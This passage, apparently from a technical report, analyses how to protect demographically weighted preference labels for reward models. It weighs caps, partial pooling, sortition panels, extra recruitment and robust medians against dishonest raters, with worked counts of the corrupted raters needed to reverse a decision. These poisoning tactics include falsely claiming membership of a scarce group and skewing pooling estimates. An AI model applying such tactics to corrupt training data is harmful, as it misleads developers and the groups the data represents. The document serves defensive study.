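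They tested the rule on two tasks, recognising handwritten digits and predicting the next character in Shakespeare's plays. When one client claimed to have 10 million examples, training quickly deteriorated, even when the server combined the updates with a median or a trimmed mean. With the cap and either of those robust methods, training withstood attacks by 10% of the clients. Without attackers, capped weights worked about as well as uncapped ones, and ignoring the weights was clearly worse. The same failure can occur without any exaggeration. In *Who Pays for Byzantine Robustness?*, Malkani (2026) found that a weighted median collapsed when the attacker was one hospital that really held 53% of the data.

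But the tolerance has to fit the decision. Portnoy and colleagues set α to 10% and α* to 50%, the point at which a median breaks down. In the running example, the heaviest 10% of raters hold 18% of the weight, so these settings would not change D's weights, and three corrupted raters could still reverse the result. For a close vote, α* has to be about the size of the lead.

With the cap, a majority rater who falsely claims to belong to D roughly triples their influence instead of increasing it tenfold. But D's total weight, which full weights hold at 10%, now grows with each new member until D has 34. If ten of the 990 majority raters falsely claimed membership and all chose B, D would hold 6% of the weight and A's share would fall to 49.8%, which is higher than the 49% without a cap but still reverses the decision.

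Recruiting more members of D can lower their weights to the same level while keeping the group's full 10% share. If 34 of the 1,000 raters belonged to D and the same percentages preferred A, each member's weight would be 2.9. The standard error would be 1.7 points, and an attacker would need seven replacements in D rather than five. A cap therefore makes most sense when the developer cannot find the 24 additional members or cannot verify who they are.

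### Caps in preference training

No published work seems to have tested a cap on demographic weights in preference training, with or without attackers. Sana and colleagues mention clipping weights to control variance when a few raters hold much of the weight, but none of the five models they compared had clipped weights. Their weighted model used the selection probabilities directly, which have a built-in limit of 1.

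Based on the arithmetic, a cap would probably help most where few raters judge the same pair. When one member of D and five other raters compare two responses, a cap of 3 cuts that member's share of the weight from 69% to 38%, so they can no longer outvote the other five. In a training batch of 32 labels with one from D, the same cap cuts that label's share from 26% to 9%, which should make training steadier.

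A cap offers less protection on topics few people write about. In the earlier example of labels about a medicine, the cap reduces the dishonest rater's share of the weight only from 88% to 67%.

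## Partial pooling: borrowing strength from other groups

A cap of 3 cuts D's weight by the same amount on every question, whether D disagrees with the other raters by 40 points or not at all. Partial pooling adapts to each question. It pulls a small group's estimate towards what the other groups predict, and pulls less when the group has more members or the groups differ a lot from one another. The best-known version is multilevel regression and poststratification (MRP), which Andrew Gelman recommended on his blog as a remedy for the noise in the 2016 Daybreak poll.

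### The two steps of MRP

MRP starts with a regression that predicts people's answers from their traits. Giordano, Cima and colleagues (2026), in *Locally Equivalent Weights for Multilevel Regression and Poststratification*, applied it to a Twitter survey of 4,364 women married to men, to estimate how many such women in the United States had kept their surname. Their regression uses the same S-shaped function as the Bradley–Terry model:

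P(kept her surname) = σ(baseline + age effect + education effect + state effect + effect of the decade she married)

The regression is multilevel because it estimates related effects together. For example, it treats state effects as draws from a bell curve centred on zero and estimates the curve's width from the data. If most states look alike, the curve is narrow, and the regression treats an unusual result from a state with five respondents mostly as noise.

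The second step, poststratification, predicts the share in every cell (every combination of traits) and averages the predictions in proportion to the cells' populations. The regression can predict the share in an empty cell by adding up the effects of its traits, so nobody has to merge cells. *Artificially Intelligent Opinion Polling* (Cerina and Duch, 2023) used 117,844 cells to estimate voting in the 2020 US election, and some of them stood for less than one person.

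In the Twitter survey, 46% of the women had kept their surname. MRP lowered the estimate to 29% and raking lowered it to 26%. Giordano and colleagues calculated how much each estimate changes when one person's answer changes slightly, which is the per-rater influence on another scale. Many of the raking weights were over 30 times the average, enough for one woman to move the result by about 0.7 points. The corresponding weights for MRP were much closer to zero, and its standard error was 1.6 points, compared with 2.1 for raking. MRP was therefore less noisy here, but we can't tell whether it was more accurate because the true figure is unknown.

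### The shrinkage factor

For a single set of groups, a short formula comes close to the full regression. The statistician Yajuan Si presents it as a blend of each group's own average and the average of the whole sample. The weight on the group's own average is the shrinkage factor:

λ = σ_b² / (σ_b² + σ²/n)

Here σ_b is the spread between groups (the standard deviation of their true shares), σ² is the variance of one answer, and n is the number of raters in the group. In the running example, it is simplest to pull D towards the other raters' 51.1%, which is almost the same as the sample average:

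estimate for D = λ × D's own share + (1 − λ) × the other raters' share

If λ is 1, this is ordinary post-stratification. If λ is 0, D's own answers don't count towards its estimate at all.

The variance of one answer in D is 0.24, so σ²/n is 0.024. With a spread of 10 points between groups, λ is 0.01 / (0.01 + 0.024) = 0.29, and D's estimate falls from 60% to 53.7%. With a spread of 20 points, λ is 0.63 and the estimate is 56.7%.

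| | Full weights | Cap of 3 | Pooling, spread of 10 points | Pooling, spread of 20 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A's share | 52.0% | 51.4% | 51.4% | 51.7% |
| Standard error | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points | 1.8 points |
| Influence of one member of D | 1 point | 0.3 points | 0.29 points | 0.63 points |
| Fewest replacements needed | 3 | 5 | 5 | 3 |
| Fewest insertions needed | 6 | 10 | 12 | 7 |

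With a spread of 10 points, partial pooling is practically the same as a cap of 3. With a spread of 20 points, an attacker needs no more replacements than under full weights, because A's lead shrinks along with each member's influence.

Partial pooling has the same effect as adding σ² / σ_b² imaginary raters to D who split like the majority. That is 24 raters for a spread of 10 points and 6 for a spread of 20. Insertion becomes harder because newcomers have to outvote the imaginary raters too. If ten majority raters falsely claimed to belong to D and all chose B, A's share would be 50.2% with 24 imaginary raters, compared with 49% under full weights and 49.8% under a cap of 3.

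The imaginary raters help most when there are few real ones. If only one member of D had signed up, that person could move the result by 10 points under full weights, but by only 0.4 points with 24 imaginary raters. With 100 real members, λ would be 0.81, and the imaginary raters would matter less.

Unlike a cap, the amount of pooling can change from question to question, because the data determine the spread. If the question is which of two programs runs correctly, the groups may differ by only 2 points, in which case λ is 0.02 and D's few answers add almost no noise. If the groups differ by 20 points on a question about religion, D keeps most of its influence. If D's true view on that question is 40 points from the majority's, the typical error is 2.3 points, compared with 3.2 under a cap of 3 and 2.1 under full weights.

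### How an attacker can weaken the pooling

The developer doesn't know the true spread and has to estimate it from answers that an attacker may have falsified. A standard estimate is:

estimated σ_b² = variance of the groups' observed shares − average sampling variance of those shares

If there are K groups and D's share is a distance d from the average of the others, D adds d²/K to this estimate. An attacker who pushes D's share far from that average therefore raises the estimated spread, which raises λ and gives D's corrupted answers more weight.

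This effect is stronger when there are fewer groups. For the table below, suppose the 990 raters outside D form groups of equal size and the estimated spread is 10 points before the attack. The attacker then takes over all six members of D who prefer A.

| Groups besides D | Estimated spread after the attack | λ after the attack | A's share after the attack | Fewest replacements that reverse the result |
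|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 31 points | 0.80 | 47.0% | 4 |
| 9 | 19 points | 0.60 | 48.1% | 4 |
| 45 | 12 points | 0.39 | 49.1% | 5 |
| Any number, spread fixed at 10 points | 10 points | 0.29 | 49.6% | 5 |

With two other groups, the attack undoes most of the pooling, and A's share ends up close to the 46% it would have under full weights. With 45 other groups, most of the pooling remains. Small attacks are less effective at undoing the pooling. The first replacement slightly strengthens it, because lowering D's support for A from 60% to 50% brings D closer to the majority.

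All groups share one estimated spread, so an attack on D also affects groups that nobody has attacked. With nine other groups, the attack in the table would raise λ from 0.29 to 0.60 for any other group of ten raters, which would also increase the influence of any careless rater in that group. Giordano and colleagues note that estimating the spread can make MRP non-linear in the answers. One rater's influence then depends on how everyone else answered, so adding up individual influences can misestimate the effect of a coordinated attack.

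A tight prior limits the damage. A prior is an assumption about the spread that the developer makes before seeing the answers. The prior matters most when there are few groups, because the data then contain little evidence about the spread. Cerina and Duch point out that weak priors hardly shrink the effects of traits with fewer than three levels. If a developer records membership of D as a yes-or-no trait, it has only two levels, so the prior largely determines how strong the pooling is.

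Published priors differ greatly. Cerina and Duch's prior for traits such as ethnicity has an average spread of about 20 points when opinion is evenly divided. The prior that Petrova and colleagues used to rank language models has an average spread of roughly 3 points per trait. In the running example, these spreads give a λ of 0.63 and 0.04, respectively.

The safest choice is probably to estimate the spread from thousands of earlier comparisons and then hold it constant. An attacker who targets only a few prompts would hardly affect that estimate. The developer would be less able to adapt the spread to each question, but could still set different spreads for broad topics such as religion and programming.

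### What a distinct minority loses

A fixed or tight prior can't distinguish an attack from an honest disagreement. Suppose only 20% of D truly prefer A, and two of its ten raters say so. With a spread of 10 points, partial pooling estimates D's support at 42%. If six of the ten raters preferred A instead, and an attacker took over four of them, the answers and the estimate would be the same. The imaginary raters reduce the effect of an attack and of the minority's real view alike, and D would need 96 members before its own answers made up 80% of its estimate.

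Good predictors reduce this drawback. MRP pulls a cell towards the prediction for people with similar traits, which can be far from the overall average. If D's members are mostly old and 58% of old raters outside D prefer A, the regression might pull D towards 58% instead of 51.1%. With a λ of 0.29, D's estimate would then be 58.6%, close to its own 60%.

Poor predictors can introduce errors into MRP that raking avoids. In the surname survey, raking and MRP both used education and decade of marriage separately, not in combination. Raking still came close to the right population shares for the combinations, but Giordano and colleagues found a substantial imbalance with MRP. If the effect of education on keeping a surname has changed over the decades, MRP could miss the change. It could likewise miss a preference that exists only among, say, young rural members of a religious minority. Cerina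 and Duch warn that excessive pooling makes MRP's confidence intervals too narrow, and that results can be extremely sensitive to the choice of predictors for each state or other unit.

Partial pooling also can't correct for who chooses to leave a rating. Morandi and Viswanathan (2026), in *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, tested this with simulated ratings of about 10,000 chatbot answers, grouped into 18 topics. Answers that GPT-4 had scored at least 7 out of 10 counted as good, and 62.5% met that threshold. In the simulation, dissatisfied users were up to ten times as likely as satisfied ones to leave a rating.

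| Method | Estimated share of good answers | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Simple average of the ratings | 26% | Not given |
| Partial pooling across topics | 36% | 33% to 40% |
| Partial pooling with priors on who responds | 55% | 38% to 72% |

Ordinary partial pooling produced narrow intervals, but none contained the true figure in 50 repetitions. This happened because each topic has three unknowns: the share of good answers, the response rate of satisfied users and the response rate of dissatisfied users. The data provide only the number of ratings and how many were positive. Many combinations of the three unknowns fit these two numbers equally well, so more pooling doesn't help.

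The successful version added the assumptions that about 7% of satisfied users respond and that dissatisfied users are about 2.5 times as likely to respond. Its interval contained the true figure in all 50 repetitions. The test somewhat favored this version, since the average response rate of satisfied users in the simulation was also 7%. When satisfied and dissatisfied users were equally likely to respond, the added assumptions led to an error of 12.5 points, compared with 2.5 for the simple average.

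Morandi and Viswanathan assume that all feedback is honest and describe coordinated manipulation as an open problem. Their successful method could be risky under attack. It attributes many negative ratings partly to unhappy users being more vocal, so it would discount some of an attacker's negative ratings but might amplify fake positive ones.

### From shares to a reward model

MRP estimates what share of a population would choose A over B, but a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. Using MRP to train a reward model is harder than capping weights, which gives each rater one weight for the whole dataset.

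MRP normally needs a separate model for each outcome. In the comments on Gelman's post, Dean Eckles pointed out that each respondent's implicit weight therefore changes from question to question, which is one source of the method's efficiency. A separate model, like a data-driven cap, can't be estimated for a prompt with only one label.

Modelling many questions jointly is possible but quickly becomes unwieldy. *Multivariate MRP* (Goplerud and Auslen, 2025) reports that existing applications almost always estimate one variable at a time. The paper's method treats every combination of answers as a separate category. That is practical for a few survey questions, but 20 choices between two responses would produce over a million categories.

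If many raters judge the same pair, the developer can use MRP's estimate as a soft label. Instead of 1,000 separate choices, the reward model would get one training target of 51.4%, with the loss:

loss = −0.514 × log σ(gap) − 0.486 × log σ(−gap)

This method could suit a small set of contested prompts for which the developer collects many labels. For the rest of the data, the pooling has to happen inside the scoring function, which adds a small adjustment for each group to a shared score.

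Petrova and colleagues use partial pooling for their leaderboard. Each language model has a baseline skill plus adjustments for the rater's age, ethnicity and politics. The regression pulls these adjustments towards zero, and census shares then determine how much each one counts. Partial pooling is useful even with over 23,000 participants, because each demographic group made only 1,848 to 2,636 comparisons across 28 language models. On average, each model appeared in about 130 to 190 comparisons per group.

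The leaderboard averages the groups' skill scores instead of their preference shares, which can change the winner. Suppose 45% of the majority and 90% of D prefer A. If D is 10% of the population, A's overall share is 49.5%, so B wins. A's score minus B's is −0.20 in the majority and 2.20 in D, which gives a weighted average of 0.04, so A wins on scores. This happens because averaging scores gives extra influence to groups that are nearly unanimous.

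This extra influence also helps attackers. If an attacker took over five of D's members in the running example, 10% of D would still prefer A. Averaging shares would give A 47%, while averaging unpooled scores would give the equivalent of 45.5%. If D became unanimous for B, its score gap would have no lower limit, so the population-share ceiling would no longer limit D's effect on the result, and only the pull towards the other groups would keep that effect finite. A developer who pools scores should therefore convert them to shares before averaging across groups.

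### Sharing features across groups

SharedRep-RLHF, the method of Mukherjee and colleagues, builds partial pooling into the reward model itself. It learns a set of features from everyone's labels and then learns how much each group values each feature:

group's score = w₁ × feature 1 + w₂ × feature 2 + … + w_K × feature K

The weights w are never negative and add up to 1. With few features, D's ten raters have to determine only a few weights instead of a whole reward model. Mukherjee and colleagues derive an error bound for each group that shrinks with the square root of the total number of labels across all groups. If each rater in the example supplied one label, D's bound would be ten times smaller than one based on D's labels alone, ignoring constants. The real gain is probably smaller, because only D's own labels can show how D weighs the features.

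They used simulated raters to compare this with MaxMin-RLHF, which trains a separate reward model for each group. For film reviews, the majority wanted short texts, and the minority mostly wanted positive ones but also cared about length. For maths problems, both groups gave some weight to correct answers, but the majority mainly wanted short answers and the minority mainly wanted guiding questions. The table shows how well the finished language models satisfied the minority.

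| Minority's share of the data | Reviews, separate models | Reviews, shared features | Maths, separate models | Maths, shared features |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.59 | 0.69 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| 5% | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.14 | 0.29 |
| 10% | 0.65 | 0.71 | 0.19 | 0.29 |
| 15% | Not tested | Not tested | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 20% | 0.67 | 0.72 | 0.30 | 0.27 |
| Trained on the true preferences | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.41 | 0.41 |

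Sharing features helped most when data from the minority was scarce. On the maths problems, separate models did better once the minority supplied 15% of the data, as one would expect if its own labels had become more informative than the majority's. The design favoured sharing because the two groups had something in common in both tasks. A real minority might care about something that the majority's labels barely reflect, and the shared features might then omit it.

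Mukherjee and colleagues didn't test corrupted labels. Everyone's labels shape the shared features, so ten dishonest raters can do little beyond changing the mix of those features in D's reward model. That should limit how strange the model can become. But the method keeps the worst-group objective of MaxMin-RLHF, so a corrupted mix could still have a large effect if D has the lowest score.

### Pooling individual raters

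Partial pooling can also work on individuals instead of groups. Raj (2026), in *PEBS*, applied it to PRISM, whose participants scored responses from 0 to 100. Some people give high scores to everything, and some use only the middle of the scale. Raj first trained an ordinary reward model on the participants' choices and then fitted two numbers for each rater:

rater's score = slope × reward model's score + offset

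The method treats each rater as a group and shrinks that person's slope and offset towards the population average, using the same formula for λ. Here n is the person's number of ratings, which ranged from 6 to 144. On held-out ratings from 1,394 people, the typical error was 25.5 points with one slope and offset for everyone, 23.7 with separate unpooled fits, and 23.3 with partial pooling. Pooling therefore added little to the gain from fitting each person separately. It helped most for people with few ratings. Partial pooling beat the common fit once each person had five ratings, whereas unpooled fits needed about 20 to match it.

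The method adds less for preference labels than for scores. Most of the reduction in error came from the raters' offsets, which cancel out when a rater compares two responses, and a positive slope never changes which response ranks higher. The reward model ranked 68.3% of pairs correctly both with and without the pooling.

Raj also checked whether demographics explained the differences between raters. Of six traits, only gender had a clear link to raters' slopes or offsets, and it explained less than 2% of the variation in offsets. Demographic weighting could still matter, because slopes and offsets describe how people use a rating scale, and two groups could use the scale identically and still prefer different responses.

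Shrinkage helped 71.9% of the raters and hurt 28.1%. Raj warns that it pulls people with few ratings hardest towards the average, which is a problem if they mostly come from underrepresented groups. Raj recommends checking minority raters separately when unusual views matter.

PEBS is the only one of these methods that has been tested against dishonest raters. Raj reversed some ratings and, in a separate test, added adversarial users. Partial pooling had a lower average error than the unpooled alternative at every level of corruption, though the figures are only in an accompanying data release. However, an attacker can reverse a close decision while barely changing the average error. No published study seems to have measured how many corrupted members of a small group it takes to do that when a reward model uses partial pooling.

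## Choosing a representative panel instead of weighting everyone

Caps and partial pooling limit how much D's ten members can affect the result, but they don't make the group any larger. A developer can instead change whose labels go into training, either by selecting a balanced panel from the existing raters or by recruiting more people from D. Each panel member has about as much influence as a heavily weighted rater, but recruitment lowers the influence of each member of D if the developer can find more people to recruit.

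### A lottery over panels

Organisers of citizens' assemblies, in which ordinary people meet to discuss a policy question, have long had to deal with unrepresentative pools of volunteers. They invite thousands of randomly chosen people, but some groups, such as graduates, are more likely than others to volunteer. *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies* (Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues, 2021) describes the usual remedy. The organisers set quotas, such as 19 to 21 women on a panel of 40, and use a random procedure to choose a panel that meets them all. Volunteers from underrepresented groups then have a higher chance of selection than other volunteers.

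Flanigan and colleagues wanted to keep volunteers' chances of selection as equal as the quotas allow. Their rule, leximin, makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the second-lowest, and so on. In nine of ten real pools, an older method gave some volunteers almost no chance of selection. Leximin gave everyone at least 26% of the chance they would have had without quotas.

Sana and colleagues apply this lottery to preference labels and call the method Democratic Preference Optimization. One version draws a single panel and trains only on its members' labels. The other keeps every rater's labels and weights them by the rater's chance of selection.

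In the running example, D has only ten raters, so a panel with 10% of its places for D can have at most 100 members. On a panel of that size, all ten get a place, and each of the other 990 raters has a chance of 90 / 990, or 9.1%. A member of D therefore has 11 times the weight of anyone else, as under post-stratification. The two methods give the same weights when there is only one trait, but with several traits the lottery is closer to raking, since Sana and colleagues also set their quotas one trait at a time.

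### Why the weights match the average panel

Let Lᵢ be the average loss on rater i's labels, πᵢ the rater's chance of selection, and k the size of the panel. Training on one panel minimises:

panel loss = (1/k) × sum of Lᵢ over the panel's members

Over many draws, rater i would sit on a share πᵢ of the panels and add Lᵢ / k to the loss each time. The average over all draws is therefore:

average panel loss = (1/k) × (π₁L₁ + π₂L₂ + … + πₙLₙ)

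Every panel has k members, so the raters' chances of selection add up to k. Dividing by k turns the sum into an average of the raters' losses, weighted by those chances, which is the loss that the weighted version minimises.

The match holds only on average across panels, but the developer trains on just one. In the running example, A's share averages 52% across panels, but the result from a panel of 100 has a standard error of 5.0 points, compared with 2.1 for weighting all 1,000 raters. Even with honest raters, about 29% of the panels drawn from this pool would prefer B. A developer who disliked a result could also draw another panel. *Fair, Manipulation-Robust, and Transparent Sortition* (Baharav and Flanigan, 2024) explains that some assemblies guard against this by publishing an anonymised list of panels, usually 1,000, and drawing one of them live.

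Weighting also never gives a smaller effective sample size than the panel. Kish's formula puts that size at k² / Σπ². No chance π exceeds 1, so Σπ² is at most Σπ, which equals k, and the effective sample size is at least k. In the running example it is 550, against 100 for the panel. The weighted version should therefore do better on noise alone.

### The experiment

A representative panel did worse when Sana and colleagues tested one using the PRISM conversations. They set quotas to match US adults on seven traits, including religion, education and marital status. The largest panel that met the quotas had 145 of the 1,394 raters. They used DPO to train Llama models with 1, 3 and 8 billion parameters directly on the labels, and also trained models on a subset of American raters that PRISM had matched to the census.

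The evaluation used the 75 principles that Americans had helped write for Anthropic's *Collective Constitutional AI*. GPT-5.2 wrote 40 questions for each principle and ranked the models' answers five times per question. The table gives the results for the largest model. The last column is the average number of rival models, out of four, that each model beat.

| Training data | Raters | Pairs | Average uses of each pair | Rivals beaten |
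|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panel | 145 | 5,737 | 20 | 2.46 |
| US census subset | 230 | 9,541 | 12 | 2.12 |
| Full pool, weighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 2.01 |
| Full pool, unweighted | 1,394 | 57,750 | 2 | 1.93 |
| No preference training | None | None | None | 1.49 |

In direct comparisons, the panel-trained model beat the unweighted one 61.8% of the time, and the weighted model beat the unweighted one 52.0%. The models ranked in the same order at all three sizes. The weighted model's lead over the unweighted one grew from 0.04 rivals at 1 billion parameters to 0.08 at 8 billion.

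The panel may have done so much better than the weights because its labels were repeated more often in training. Better representation can't easily explain the gap, since both methods aim at the same mix of raters. Every model trained for the same number of steps, so each panel label came up ten times as often as each label from the full pool. Sana and colleagues retrained the panel model for fewer steps, until its parameters had moved about as far as those of the full-pool models, and the models' ranking did not change. But that shorter run still used each pair about 12 times. They also drew only one panel, and they did not train a model on 145 raters chosen without quotas, which would have shown whether any small set of raters does as well.

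Only 56 of the panel's 145 members were in PRISM's US study locale, and 27 were in the UK. Yet the panel-trained model beat the one trained on American raters in 57.6% of comparisons based on principles written by Americans. Sana and colleagues suggest that leximin may have covered scarce combinations of traits better. Another possible explanation is that the panel matched seven traits, whereas the US subset matched three. Both explanations are untested.

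The weighted run behind the 52.0% result applied demographic weights and also divided each rater's weight by their number of pairs, while the unweighted run counted every pair equally. Some of the small gain may therefore come from that division rather than from demographic weighting.

### The influence of each panelist

Sana and colleagues don't consider dishonest raters, but the loss gives each panelist 1/145 of the total weight, or 0.69%. The average rater in the full pool has 1/1,394, or 0.072%, so a panelist has about 9.6 times as much influence.

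The weighted version has the same ceiling. No weight can exceed 1 and the weights add up to 145, so no rater can hold more than 0.69% of the total. Some raters are probably close to that limit. If no panel larger than 145 could meet the quotas, some scarce category had probably run out of people, and its members would then be on nearly every panel.

Two dishonest panelists would be enough to supply 1% of the training weight, and eight would be enough to supply 5%. Early attacks on preference data worked in this range. In the unweighted pool, it would take 14 and 70 average raters to reach the same shares.

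In the running example, weighting lets ten raters each move the result by 1 point and the other 990 by 0.091 points each. A panel gives that 1-point influence to all 100 of its members and none to the other 900 raters. If A has 52 of the panel's 100 votes, an attacker needs to take over three of A's supporters on the panel to make A lose, and they no longer have to belong to D.

Before the draw, nobody knows which majority raters will get a place, so an attacker would have to take over about 33 of them to expect three on the panel. *Maximally Random Sortition* (De Azevedo and Gölz, 2026) notes that political theorists value this unpredictability as an obstacle to bribery. The draw doesn't protect D, because all ten of its members are certain to be chosen. After the draw, the developer has to keep the names of all 100 panelists secret so that an attacker can't target them.

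A small panel is easier to vet. A developer can check the identities of 100 people, and read samples of their work, far more thoroughly than for 1,000. If the labels don't exist yet, the developer can also draw the panel first and spend the whole budget on its members, so that each labels ten times as many pairs. These extra labels add less information than the same number from new people would.

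### Claiming a scarce trait to get a place

A lottery with quotas rewards raters for falsely claiming a group about as much as weighting does. If a majority rater in the example claims to belong to D, 11 people compete for ten places, and the rater's chance of selection rises from 9.1% to 91%.

Leximin makes this problem worse when there are several traits. Baharav and Flanigan explain that it raises the lowest chances without regard to the highest. A volunteer who guesses which combination of traits the panel needs can report that combination and become certain of a place. The opposite rule, which makes the highest chance as low as possible, resists manipulation well but often leaves many people with no chance at all. Their compromise, Goldilocks, penalises both extremes by minimising:

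(highest chance ÷ average chance) + (average chance ÷ lowest chance)

On data from real assemblies, it came close to the best achievable value for both the highest and the lowest chance of selection. De Azevedo and Gölz propose choosing a panel at random, with equal probability, from all those that meet the quotas. They prove that this limits manipulation as well as any rule can, under certain assumptions about the pool. Finding such a panel is computationally hard, but their program did so for 78 of 86 real lotteries.

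Neither rule would help in the running example. With a single trait, the quota gives D ten places, so any rule that treats its 11 recorded members alike must give each a 10/11 chance of selection. Baharav and Flanigan similarly find that no rule can do much about manipulation if some combination of traits has very few members in the pool.

A larger pool helps. If the developer drew the same panel of 100 from 10,000 raters, 100 of them from D, falsely claiming to belong to D would raise a rater's chance of selection only from 0.9% to 9.9%. But the developer would have to find 90 more members of D, and might not need a panel after finding them.

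### Recruiting more members of D

In the next table, the pool still has 1,000 raters, but new members of D replace some of the majority. A's weighted share stays at 52%, assuming 60% of D and 51.1% of the others still prefer A.

| | 10 members | 50 members | 100 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight of each member of D | 10 | 2 | 1 |
| Effective sample size (Kish) | 550 | 950 | 1,000 |
| Standard error of A's share | 2.1 points | 1.6 points | 1.6 points |
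| Standard error of D's own share | 15 points | 6.9 points | 4.9 points |
| Influence of one member of D | 1 point | 0.2 points | 0.1 points |
| Replacements needed in D | 3 | 11 | 21 |
| Insertions needed in D | 6 | 26 | 51 |
| Replacements needed elsewhere | 23 | 22 | 21 |

The first 40 recruits remove nearly all of the extra noise. The next 50 barely change the standard error of the overall result, but they almost double the number of raters an attacker must take over in D. A developer who worries only about noise can therefore stop recruiting much earlier than one who worries about attacks.

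Including more than 100 members of D would mainly help a developer who wants to know what D prefers. With 200 members, the standard error of D's share would fall to 3.5 points. But the remaining 800 raters would each have slightly more influence, and an attacker could reverse the overall result by taking over 18 of them.

Finding members of a small group can cost more than paying them. According to *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* (2024), its 1,500 participants cost about £14,850 at £9 an hour, or £9.90 each. At that price, 90 more members of D would cost £891. If D makes up 1% of a platform's users, the developer would have to screen about 9,000 people to find them, and a one-minute screening survey at the same hourly rate would add £1,350. Specialist labelling firms cost more. Zhang and colleagues report that the annotators for Meta's Community Alignment dataset earned between $28 and $90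 an hour.

### Where supply runs out

The people a panel needs may not be on the recruitment platform. *The PRISM Alignment Dataset* recruited through Prolific, which had 100,585 workers who spoke fluent English and lived in the country of their birth. About 70% of them were in the United States or the United Kingdom. The study that covered Asia outside Israel had only 32 eligible workers, so it could not have recruited 100 raters at any fee.

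Even in the two countries with the most available participants, quotas did not guarantee a sample that matched the population. Prolific's representative samples don't match combinations of traits, and if a place for someone over 65 takes too long to fill, the platform gives it to another group. The researchers later tried to resample the participants to fit the census more closely, but they had no Asian women aged 45 to 54. The American subset ended up with 230 people instead of the planned 300.

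Zhang and colleagues had more money but still struggled to recruit a balanced group of annotators. They gave their supplier demographic targets, missed them, and ran a second round of recruitment aimed at the groups they lacked. People over 55 had so much trouble with the labelling software that they needed help by video call. Men made up 69% of the Indian annotators. The researchers then used the selection algorithm of Flanigan and colleagues to pick balanced subsets. In France, people over 55 were 8% of all annotators and 17% of the balanced subset. The researchers could not balance the subsets by education, partly because every annotator had to know some English.

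Petrova and colleagues came closest to deliberate oversampling. They recruited similar numbers for each of 22 demographic groups, whatever the group's share of the population, and corrected the proportions afterwards with census data. Small groups then need low weights instead of high ones. The study covered only two countries because of its budget and the need for census figures. Other developers should avoid one weakness in the design, which let people who qualified for several groups do the task once for each, for full pay each time. A false claim to another group could therefore earn someone a second fee.

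A developer can avoid crowdwork platforms by starting from an existing survey. Agarwal and colleagues drew their respondents from a survey programme that interviewed nationally representative samples in 92 countries, mostly face to face, which makes it much harder to pose as a member of another group. But those respondents never compared chatbot answers. Language models read each person's survey answers and wrote about 250 pairs of responses, each with the ranking that person would supposedly give. The pairs lost some of the information in the survey answers. A simple classifier could identify a respondent's country 89% of the time from the survey answers but only 78% from the generated pairs. Sampling in proportion to the population also leaves small groups with few respondents, since a group with 1% of a country's people gets about one of the country's 100 places.

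The recruitment table assumes that every recruit really belongs to D. If 81 of the 90 recruits were impostors who answered like the majority, the effective sample size would still be 1,000, but A's share would be 51.3%, almost the same as in the original pool without weights.

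## Robust aggregation and screening inside a small group

If the developer can't find more members of D, it has to rely on the ten in the pool, some of whom may be dishonest. It can combine their answers with a rule that limits how much any one person can change the result, or try to identify and remove the dishonest raters. Both are much harder with ten people than with a thousand.

### A limit on each rater's pull

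When raters give scores, neither the mean nor the median limits how far one rater can move the result. The median withstands extreme scores, but Allouah and colleagues show that one rater can still change it by a large amount. Suppose a million people give a score of 0, another million give 10, and ties are broken towards 0, so the median is 0. One more score of 10 moves it to 10.

Lipschitz resilience requires that adding or removing one voter move a result by no more than L, so F dishonest newcomers can move it by at most F × L. Taking over an honest voter can move it by up to 2L, because the attacker removes one score and adds another.

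Their quadratically regularised median achieves this. It is the value z that minimises:

z² / (2L) + sum of |z − score| over all voters

Without the first term, this would be the ordinary median. Each score pulls z towards itself with a strength of 1, however far away it is. The first term pulls z back towards 0 with a strength of z / L. Unless z lands exactly on someone's score, the two balance when:

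z = L × (number of scores above z − number of scores below z)

A new voter changes the total pull on z by at most 1. The pull towards 0 grows by 1 whenever z moves by L, so z moves at most L before the pulls balance again.

Suppose each of D's ten members states how much better A is than B, with 0 meaning equally good. The six who prefer A answer 4 and the four who prefer B answer −4. An attacker then takes over some of A's supporters and makes them answer −1,000.

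| Rule | No attack | One taken over | Three taken over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 0.8 | −99.6 | −300.4 |
| Median | 4 | 0 | −4 |
| Regularised median, L = 1 | 2 | 0 | −4 |
| Regularised median, L = 0.1 | 0.2 | 0 | −0.4 |

With L = 0.1, three attackers move the result by only 0.6, but that still changes the preference from A to B. Lowering L further would shrink A's lead and the attackers' effect in the same proportion. The rule is therefore much better at limiting exaggerated scores than at protecting a close decision.

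### Voting rights and the price of the limit

The rule uses demographic weights as voting rights. It multiplies each voter's term in the sum by a weight w, so a voter can move the result by at most L × w. This limit is 11 times as high for a member of D as for a majority rater.

In the full running example, let a vote for A count as 1 and a vote for B as −1, and set L to 0.001. A has 520 units of weight and B has 480, so z is 0.04, which corresponds to the usual 52%. Each member of D who switches to B lowers z by 0.02, so three of them can still reverse the result. The developer would have to cap the voting rights to make a reversal harder.

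The regularised median is more useful when very few people judge an item. If one member of D is the only person to score a pair, the mean and the median both equal that person's score, but the regularised median with L = 0.001 stays within 0.01 of its default of 0, whatever the score. Allouah and colleagues had this case in mind, since an ordinary median offers no protection on an item that only attackers have scored.

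The limit also reduces the influence of honest raters. If all ten members of D gave a score of 4 and had equal voting rights, the regularised median with L = 0.1 would be only 1. It would take 40 unanimous raters to reach 4. With L = 0.4, ten raters would be enough, but three replacements could then move the result by up to 2.4. Allouah and colleagues found the same trade-off in their full voting system, which also adjusts for people's different rating scales. The number of voters that guarantees recovery of a unanimous opinion is proportional to 1 / L.

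Tournesol, a website where over 10,000 active users have compared YouTube videos, uses a related rule with L = 0.1. *Solidago* (Hoang, Beylerian and colleagues, 2022) describes its scoring system. Users earn voting rights of up to 1 by having a trusted email address or having other users vouch for them. Scores start at 0, and the site converts them to a scale from −100 to 100. With L = 0.1, three users with full voting rights can therefore raise a video to at most 29, and ten users to at most 71. In simulations, a higher L made the scores more accurate when most users were trustworthy.

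A modest score is reasonable for a video that few people have watched, but for D it would mean treating the group as nearly indifferent on every question. The developer could instead use the majority's score as the default, which would be partial pooling with a limit on each rater's influence. Neither choice would extend the guarantee to a reward model, because the proofs cover scores for a fixed list of items. In reward model training, a label also affects the scores of responses that nobody has rated.

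### Leaving out one rater at a time

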